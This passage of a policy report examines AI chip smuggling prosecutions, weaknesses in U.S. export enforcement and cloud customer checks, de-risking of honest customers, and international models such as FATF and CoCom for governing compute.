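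The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale calculation from CNAS. Epoch AI's other calculation starts with public allegations of smuggling involving the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s, nine tenths of which come from two cases. Epoch AI then had to guess what share of smuggling becomes public. It chose a median of 25 percent, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. It seems safe to conclude that smuggling is large enough to matter, but not that anyone knows its size to within a factor of five.

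### The smuggling prosecutions

These are the main American cases of 2025 and 2026. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes a common pattern of front companies, false documents and, usually, a stop in Southeast Asia.

| Case | What prosecutors describe | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s sent through Malaysia and Thailand by a supposed property company | $3.89 million in payments from China | Charges since November 2025 |
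| Hao Global, Texas | H100s and H200s exported under false descriptions | At least $160 million, including attempts | Company and owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Super Micro servers | Servers ordered by a company in Southeast Asia and forwarded to China | $2.5 billion ordered; at least $510 million diverted in a few weeks | One guilty plea; charges against three others |
| Earthmade Computer, California | Servers sent from Los Angeles through Kuala Lumpur | More than $300 million | Owner arrested in October 2026 |

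Another group in the investigation that caught Hao Global allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels on chips in American warehouses with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* adds that the group's paperwork described the chips as generic computer parts.

The Super Micro case is the most instructive for cloud computing. Prosecutors charged three people: co-founder Wally Liaw, broker Willy Sun and a manager in the company's Taiwan office. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to pose as the final user. When Super Micro's compliance staff came to audit the servers in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly showed them thousands of non-working replicas. Before a Commerce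 Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the replicas.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw is awaiting trial. He and the other defendants are presumed innocent.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Sam Shao, whom The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) describes as a Chinese national who used his own companies to hide the real buyers. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, and its customers. Epoch AI had counted Megaspeed and the Super Micro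 case separately, so it may have counted some chips twice. Together the two cases make up nine tenths of its list.

Megaspeed had already attracted attention because it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. If the allegations are true, the cloud provider was part of the smuggling operation, much as in the second route CNAS modelled. A government that relies on cloud providers to check customers therefore has to check the providers first, especially new ones with unusually large orders.

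Fines are poorly suited to such cases. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $100 million, sells them for $150 million and risks a fine of twice the purchase price. The scheme is profitable on average if the chance of a fine is below 25 percent. If the servers sell for $200 million, that threshold rises to 50 percent. At Seagate's much lower profit margin, a 7 percent chance of a fine of twice the sales would have made the business unprofitable. A shell company also can't pay a large fine, so deterrence has to come mainly from the threat of prison.

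CNAS suggests rewarding whistleblowers, as the US securities regulator does by giving them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. This could work well at a cloud provider, where a salesperson or support engineer might learn who a customer's real owner is. It would work less well at a front company with no money to pay a penalty.

### Occasional checks and standing supervision

BIS monitors exports partly through end-use checks, in which an official visits the foreign buyer to verify that the goods are there and being used as promised. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. Officers stationed abroad did about 88 percent of the checks. There were only 12 of these officers in June 2025, according to Axios (2025), which works out at roughly 135 checks each.

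In fiscal year 2024 BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after shipment, or about one in 10,000. This low rate is less worrying than how BIS handled the checks it did select, because most exports are ordinary goods that don't need inspection. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed 642 checks from five years and found that 99 were still open, including 23 that BIS had never carried out. In 13 other cases BIS had failed to put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on its watch list. Managers didn't know about the backlog until the auditors told them, partly because BIS's computer system can't send reminders.

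BIS is short of staff. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, the number of positions from 299 to 669, and the number of officers abroad from 25 to 65. Money alone won't fix BIS's management problems. GAO found in 2025 that BIS's total funding had roughly doubled since 2013, yet the agency had no long-term plan for what staff it needed. Commerce agreed it should write one, then told GAO it would not respond further.

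Banks are under much closer supervision. Examiners review a bank's anti-money-laundering program at every regular examination, normally every 12 to 18 months, and some work inside the largest banks all year. They can read customer files, test whether the monitoring software catches suspicious payments, and order changes before anyone proves a crime. Gara and colleagues found that Italian banks filed more reports after on-site inspections.

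Supervision still failed at TD for years. The bank had paid $37.5 million in 2013 for not reporting a fraudster's transactions, and afterwards regulators and its own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring. So regular visits can reveal a problem without solving it if the supervisor waits too long to impose a serious penalty. But the examiners at least had a decade of records showing what the bank knew.

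The cloud rules mostly follow the export model. Under the remote access rule, BIS learns about a data centre's customers when the operator applies for a licence, and it can investigate later, but the rule doesn't provide for regular examinations. Commerce's 2024 proposal was somewhat closer to bank supervision, because providers would have certified their identity checks every year and Commerce could have audited them. But Commerce has lost track of 99 end-use checks, so it might not have read the certificates carefully.

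Standing supervision of the largest cloud providers would be fairly cheap because there are so few of them. Five examiners at each of ten companies would take 50 of the 370 extra positions that Kessler requested. They could compare a provider's customer files with its billing and electricity records. This check would be much harder to fool than a warehouse inspection, because a dummy server does no computing. Smaller providers and resellers would still need spot checks, preferably unannounced. Foreign ones would be harder to reach, but BIS could make access to their records a condition of a chip licence.

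### De-risking and justified refusal

The threat of penalties also makes firms turn away customers who have done nothing wrong. *De-risking* usually means cutting off or restricting whole categories of customers without assessing them individually, a definition the Treasury adopted in its 2023 *De-risking Strategy*. Firms often do this because checking such customers costs more than the firms earn from them.

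A refusal is justified if the law forbids the sale or the firm has good reason to distrust the particular customer. One way to tell is to ask whether better evidence from the customer could change the decision. If a provider rejects Newco because it won't explain who paid for its shares, Newco can answer the question. But an honest start-up can only wait if the provider rejects every Singaporean company less than a year old.

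The Treasury found that de-risking mostly affected small and medium-sized money transmitters, charities working in dangerous places, and foreign banks with little business to offer. The main reason was low profit, but banks also cited concerns about their reputation and unclear expectations from regulators. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an association of non-profits, two thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with financial services. Most of these had faced delays, extra fees or demands for documents, and only about 6 percent had lost an account.

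The best data on the scale of refusals concern correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks and make payments on their behalf. In *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (2020), Rice, von Peter and Boar of the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondents fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, while the value of payments grew. The decline was greater in countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money, so some of it was probably justified.

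Companies suffer measurable harm when their banks lose correspondent relationships. Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Broken relationships*, studied exporters in emerging Europe whose local banks had lost correspondents because of stricter enforcement against financial crime. The exporters sold less abroad and only partly made up for it at home, so their total revenue and employment fell. Most of these firms presumably had nothing to do with the risks that worried the correspondents.

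Since 2025, the American debate has focused on political motives for refusing customers. In August 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, against banks closing or refusing accounts because of customers' political or religious beliefs or lawful business. It directed regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a ground for criticising banks, and to look for past violations and punish them. In December 2025 one regulator reported that the nine largest national banks had restricted lawful industries, such as firearms and oil, between 2020 and 2023.

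That order doesn't help much when the motive for refusing a customer is cost, because the individual, objective risk assessments it calls for are what make small customers unprofitable. It also applies only to financial services, so a cloud provider can still refuse most customers, subject to its contracts and discrimination law.

### Start-ups, universities and small cloud firms

Suppose a university in Kazakhstan wants to rent eight H100s for a month. At Amazon's mid-2026 rate it would pay about $30,000, and the provider might make a $3,000 profit. If a proper ownership check costs $4,000, the provider loses money by accepting the university, even if the university is certain to pass. Newco's $3.7 million order would earn about $370,000 at the same margin, which would easily cover the check. The cost of checking therefore gives providers more reason to refuse small honest customers than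 large suspicious ones.

A founder's birthplace is irrelevant under the remote access rule, but a nervous sales team may use it as a shortcut for judging risk and turn away a start-up whose founder was born in China. A provider that refuses such companies in the United States could violate civil rights law, which forbids racial discrimination in contracts.

Some AI companies already refuse customers they could lawfully serve. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from its models, wherever they operate. It cited national security, so this wasn't de-risking to save money, but the ban applied even to an innocent subsidiary in Singapore.

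Small cloud firms face the same risk as small foreign banks, because the larger provider they rent from could decide that dropping its resellers is simpler than supervising them. It might even gain, since it competes with them. Some of the resellers' customers would probably move to the larger provider, but those it rejected would have fewer places to go.

Advocates can reply that very few customers are large enough to be affected. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold high enough to spare everyone outside frontier AI development. Even the much lower limit of 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to about 760 H100s, which would cost roughly $35 million a year to rent. Hardly any universities or new companies spend that much.

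This answer works well for a rule that counts each customer separately, but it is less convincing for the remote access rule, which counts all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. A hundred small Chinese-owned firms renting eight H100s each would together exceed the limit, so a Malaysian operator might refuse all of them. BIS could exclude rentals of eight chips or fewer from the total. A developer would then need 95 front companies to assemble 760 chips unnoticed, and would have trouble connecting the chips for a single training run.

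### Safeguards for refused customers

A *safe harbour* is a legal promise that a firm won't face penalties if it follows specified steps. BIS could promise not to penalise a provider that verified a customer's ultimate parent and investigated any red flags but was still deceived. Providers already have some protection because the remote access rule requires knowledge, but they can't be sure how BIS will interpret "robust due diligence". A list of sufficient checks would make them less afraid to accept unusual customers. The promise should lapse once the provider learns something new, or it would give providers a reason to stop monitoring their customers. A safe harbour also wouldn't make the Kazakh university profitable to serve.

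Customers could also have a right to know why a provider refused them. American lenders must already give specific reasons when they refuse credit. EU banks must explain in writing why they refuse a consumer a basic account, unless doing so would endanger national security or break money-laundering rules. A cloud provider could tell a start-up that it had failed to prove who owned 30 percent of its shares. The provider would have to withhold anything that revealed a confidential report or a warning from the government. A guilty customer might also use the explanation to prepare better documents. That risk seems acceptable for missing paperwork, which an honest customer can supply, but it would be unwise to explain which pattern of activity had triggered an alert.

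An appeal is useful only if somebody independent of the provider decides it quickly. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, slightly longer than Newco's entire rental. A separate reviewer might be able to answer a narrow question within two weeks, such as where a company's parent has its headquarters. The customer shouldn't have access to the chips during the appeal, because a dishonest customer could finish its work before the decision. A provider should still be free to refuse a customer for other commercial reasons, even if the customer wins its appeal.

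A reusable clearance would probably help small customers more than an appeal. An accredited checker would verify a company's owners once, and every provider could rely on the result for a year unless the ownership changed. The Kazakh university's $4,000 check would then be a single expense, which a research funder might pay. Providers would still need to watch for buyers who acquired a cleared company's shares and used its clearance. Providers should also report each year how many customers they refused, from which countries and for what reasons, because without this information nobody could tell whether the safeguards worked.

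## Rules that reach across borders

A reusable clearance would save the Kazakh university money only if providers in Virginia, Frankfurt and Kuala Lumpur all accepted it, and they are unlikely to unless their governments have similar rules on what proves ownership. Rules spread between countries in three ways. Governments can agree on a shared standard that each writes into its own law. A country can change its law under market pressure, because its companies would otherwise lose loans, customers or supplies abroad. Or a powerful country can apply its own law to companies elsewhere, whether or not their governments agree. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules spread mainly through shared standards and market pressure, while US chip controls rely more on applying US law abroad.

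### How the Financial Action Task Force works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a group of governments that sets the international standard for AML rules. The G7 countries founded it in 1989. It has about 40 members, including the United States and China, and regional partner bodies extend its network to more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026). No treaty gives it power over its members, and it can't fine anyone.

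FATF's 40 recommendations include most of the bank duties described so far. Each government decides how to put the recommendations into law. In 2022 FATF tightened its recommendation on company ownership, so that countries should require people who hold shares for someone else to disclose it. If the three employees who hold 60 percent of Newco hold the shares for their employer, they would have to disclose that under such a law.

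FATF checks countries through mutual evaluations, in which officials from some countries assess another:

1. The country submits its laws and statistics.
2. A team of foreign experts, such as a prosecutor and a bank supervisor, compares the laws with each recommendation.
3. The team visits for about two weeks, interviews officials and banks, and rates the country on 11 practical results, such as whether supervisors punish banks that break the rules.
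4. FATF's members discuss the report, adopt it and publish it.

FATF adopted the first two reports in a new round of evaluations, on Belgium and Malaysia, and said that the new evaluations emphasize results more (FATF, 2025).

FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. FATF's *grey list* (2026) covers countries that have promised to fix their weaknesses by agreed dates, under closer monitoring. In February, FATF (2026) added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea to the list, and in June it removed Algeria and Namibia after inspectors had visited them. The black list is for worse cases. FATF asks all countries to treat business with blacklisted countries as high-risk, and sometimes to impose countermeasures on them. Myanmar joined Iran and North Korea on the black list in October 2022.

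FATF's standard puts more pressure on some countries than on others. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on company ownership, but FATF never put the country on its grey list. FATF raised the rating in March 2024, after the United States opened its ownership register. A year later the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting to the register.

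### What listing does to a country

The political scientist Julia Morse has the best-known explanation of why governments obey FATF even though it can't punish them. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse argues that banks and investors use FATF's lists to judge which countries are risky. They then put less money into those countries, whose governments change their laws to get it back. Morse found that listed countries were quicker than others to adopt laws against terrorist financing that met FATF's standard. According to UCLA's summary of her 2021 book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the listed country's own banks also lobby for reform because they lose foreign business.

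A weakness of this comparison is that countries on the grey list have already promised to reform, so they might have changed their laws faster than other countries even if no investor had noticed the list.

Investors do seem to respond to grey-listing. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a study for the International Monetary Fund, estimates that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP, using machine learning to separate its effect from other influences on investment. For a country with a GDP of $400 billion, that would be about $30 billion.

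An Inter-American Development Bank study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a much smaller drop in banking and capital inflows, between 1.3 and 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. Even a drop of this size is a serious loss for a poor country. The study partly relied on comparing flows just before and just after FATF announced its decisions. Banks may pull back earlier, during the evaluation, which this comparison would miss.

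These studies show that listing is costly, but a government may still reform for other reasons, such as embarrassment or pressure from allies. Early results in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) cast doubt on the idea that market pressure drives reform. This matters for a list of countries with weak cloud rules, because embarrassment would work in much the same way, but market pressure would work only if companies had something to lose by doing business there.

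### From CoCom's veto to the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in 1950. By the end it had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. The members kept common lists of sensitive goods. To sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc, a member needed an exception, which any other member could veto.

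CoCom's veto worked only if exporters described their goods honestly. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large machine tools that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and a Norwegian company, Kongsberg, supplied the electronic controls. The Japanese licence application described simpler machines that CoCom didn't restrict, so the other members had no chance to object. The sale became public only in 1987.

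CoCom closed in March 1994, when its members no longer had a common enemy. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia but not China. They agree on a control list and exchange information about some sales and refusals, but each decides for itself what to license. If one member refuses a sale of civilian goods with military uses, another may still approve essentially the same sale, though it is supposed to tell the others, normally within 60 days.

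Wassenaar members can change the control list only by consensus, which has been hard to reach since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the United States and several allies instead adopted similar national controls on quantum computers and some chip-making equipment. Wassenaar is also less useful for controlling AI chips because Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of them, isn't a member.

A chip agreement modelled on CoCom would need only a few countries, because the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply most of the machines, chips and memory that advanced AI requires. But CoCom's members all regarded the Soviet Union as a military threat, while companies in several of these countries earn a large part of their income in China. These governments might accept common rules but still refuse to let Washington veto individual sales.

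### American law in a Taiwanese factory

The United States can also control chips without an agreement. Suppose a distributor in Taipei sells a Malaysian company H100s that TSMC made in Taiwan, and the chips never pass through the United States. The foreign direct product rule still brings the sale under American export law. It works roughly as follows:

1. The seller checks whether the chip is on the American control list. The H100 is.
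2. The seller asks how the factory made it. The rule covers a chip made directly from certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment comes from such technology. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American equipment.
3. The seller checks whether the rule covers the destination. Morrison Foerster call it a major development that the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide reach of the version for advanced chips.
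4. If so, the seller applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) as though the chip were leaving the United States, and finds that Malaysia now requires a licence.

The rule covers a chip with no American parts if the factory used American technology to make it, unlike the EAR's test for the share of American parts in a foreign product.

Foreign companies obey American export controls mainly because they need American suppliers. In May 2020 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed, and TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, then one of its largest customers. TSMC could not run its factories without American machines, spare parts and software, so losing Huawei was the smaller risk. American companies can also face penalties for goods they make abroad. Seagate received a $300 million penalty for selling foreign-made disk drives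 to Huawei.

Such a rule can take effect within weeks, without negotiation. But it gives foreign companies a reason to replace American technology, and it works only if the foreign seller needs something from the United States. A Chinese factory that already has its machines and sells only to Chinese customers can ignore most of the threat. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. The warning won't stop a data centre in Shenzhen from using the chips, though it might worry a bank in Jakarta.

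### Three groups of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 at the end of the Biden administration, tried to set terms for the whole world. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes how it divided countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 others, such as Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could obtain chips with practically no restrictions.
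- China and other arms-embargoed countries remained under the existing tight controls.
- Everyone else faced limits. A company could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. With BIS's approval as a trusted data-centre operator, it could acquire up to about 320,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027.

Companies from the favoured countries could also apply for trusted status, which would let them build data centres in most of the world. But they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the favoured countries and less than 7 percent in any other country. A company with a million chips could therefore have put at most 250,000 in the middle group of countries, with fewer than 70,000 in Malaysia.

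This applied pressure through market access, because a data-centre operator in the middle group could get far more chips by meeting American security standards. Under the caps, even a well-run country could not become a major AI centre unless Washington reclassified it.

The favoured group included only ten of the EU's 27 members. Poland and Portugal were in the middle group with Brazil and Malaysia, although they share a single market with Germany and France. EU officials worried about access to chips, and chip and AI companies complained that the rule would hold back development. BIS announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The agency said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

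The Diffusion Rule had some good features, including numerical limits and a way for companies to earn higher ones. But the United States ranked about 120 countries without first getting their agreement, including many friendly ones whose help it would need to find smuggled chips.

### The five-country licence requirement

The November 2026 rule is much narrower. Apart from its provisions on data centres with Chinese customers, it requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. The Commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system.

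All five were in the Diffusion Rule's middle group, so most of that group is now better off than it would have been. Small buyers in those five are worse off, because the new rule gives them no licence-free allowance.

The governments' first reactions were mostly cooperative. Singapore called itself a trusted business hub and said it didn't condone companies using their links to it to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country didn't want to be a transit point for chips on their way to China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule. Earlier in the year, as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI, Indonesian officials had raided the local office of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud provider at the centre of the smuggling allegations, and found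 server racks without the chips.

Malaysia has the most to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply and promised to inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements once they were clear, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also said that Malaysia had received no evidence of data-centre tenants re-exporting chips in breach of American rules.

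The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that on 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said he would accept American conditions on chips that American companies make in Malaysia, but no condition that stopped Chinese or other companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. He was talking about chip production, while the November rule mostly concerns chips arriving at data centres, so it isn't clear how far he would resist that rule. Still, a government that won't turn away Chinese investors is unlikely to be eager to inspect their data centres.

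Brazil's government is assessing the impact of the US restriction on chip imports, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz's *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (2026) points out that the rule could affect a supercomputer that the federal government plans to buy. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) objects that the rule never explains why Brazil is on the list, and suggests that the reason is a large data centre for TikTok under construction in the port of Pecém.

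FATF does this better. The evaluators who assessed Malaysia compared its bank rules with a published standard and published their findings. A country on the grey list gets a plan with deadlines and an inspection before it comes off the list. Nobody has told Brazil what it would need to fix. Exempting American companies also makes the licence requirement look like protection for American cloud providers. BIS can reasonably argue that it can punish those companies more easily, but a Malaysian competitor with honest customers still has to wait for a licence when its American rival doesn't.

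### A bank-style standard for compute

An international standard could replace some of this improvisation. Heim and colleagues cite the AML standards as a precedent. They say their scheme for cloud providers depends on many countries adopting it, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. They add that a lasting system would have to address other governments' concerns, such as privacy in data centres that serve several countries.

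In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a more ambitious system, a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments stop dangerous training runs anywhere in the world. It would combine customer checks with a global register of chips, limits built into the hardware, and audits of supply chains and usage logs. They mention possible triggers of 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a group of chips, which is about 100,000 H100s. They don't assume that governments are ready to agree. One of them belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI systems.

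Copying FATF's method would work only if several things that hold for banking also held for compute.

To agree on a standard, governments would have to want to prevent the same thing. Nearly all of them say they want to stop drug money and terrorist financing, and China joined FATF in 2007. China won't join a standard meant to keep Chinese companies away from advanced chips. It might join one against models that could help terrorists make biological weapons, but the two aims call for different rules. A rule about dangerous models should apply equally to laboratories in California and Shanghai, while the remote access rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters.

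The standard would have to mean roughly the same thing in every country. This looks achievable for computing use, because a chip's speed and the hours it ran don't vary between legal systems. Ownership is harder to define consistently, but FATF has already written a recommendation on it that countries could reuse for cloud customers.

Outsiders would need to be able to check compliance. In one way that should be easier than in banking, because a country has far fewer large data centres than bank accounts. But governments and developers would worry about foreign officials learning their secrets. Evaluators could start by reviewing a country's laws, its supervisors' records and a sample of customer files, without seeing any code. That would show whether providers checked their customers, but it would fall well short of what a Pause Button would require, because a state could still hide a military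 data centre, and one undisclosed site could be enough to continue a forbidden training run.

A country that broke the standard would also have to face consequences, and the comparison with banking is weakest here. A bank that makes payments for a badly supervised foreign bank risks a large fine, so it has a reason to withdraw. An AI developer that rents chips in a country without customer checks runs no similar risk, and some developers would prefer such a country. Chip sellers would also want to keep selling there. Market pressure could therefore favour the countries with the weakest rules unless governments made chip suppliers liable for what happened in those countries' data centres.

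The remote access rule does something like this, but it makes the system depend on American export law. A more acceptable version would have the main chip-supplying countries publish a common standard, invite evaluators from buyer countries, and promise easier licences to any country that passed. Malaysia would then have a reason to inspect its own data centres. The promise would need to survive a change of president, unlike the Diffusion Rule, which lasted four months.

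### Where the customers could go

Egan and Heim worry that a ban would push customers towards suppliers that American rules don't reach. This is usually called the displacement objection. A Chinese company that can no longer rent American chips in Malaysia could try a cloud provider in another country, or one that uses Chinese chips.

Using cloud providers outside the United States and China does little to help customers avoid the rules. In May 2025, about three quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's database of AI clusters was in the United States, 15 percent was in China, and about a tenth was elsewhere. The database covered only a small part of the world's clusters, so these shares are approximate. More importantly, providers in France or the Gulf mostly use chips designed by American companies and made with American technology, so the remote access rule covers them too. BIS might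 not catch a French provider that broke the rule, but the provider would risk losing its supply of chips.

Chinese chips are the more serious alternative because a customer who uses them in China is mostly beyond American reach, but they are in short supply. Huawei's Ascend 910C is on paper about a third as fast as a Blackwell chip, so ByteDance would need some 180,000 of them to replace the 60,000 Blackwells it may be renting from American providers. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's output has probably grown since, but other Chinese developers also want those chips. ByteDance therefore could not quickly replace many of its rented chips with Chinese ones.

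Host countries could also turn to China. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes Southeast Asian governments as facing a choice between American and Chinese technology. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use Huawei's Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the remarks a day later. The episode suggests that Malaysia was interested in Huawei's chips but didn't want to risk its access to American ones.

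While Chinese chips are scarce, exporting Huawei's Ascend chips to Malaysia would do little to increase the total available to Chinese companies, because each chip exported is one fewer for developers in China. That will change if Chinese factories become able to produce far more. China has a much larger chip industry than India had when it built the Param, and customers who can't rent American chips will help pay for its expansion.
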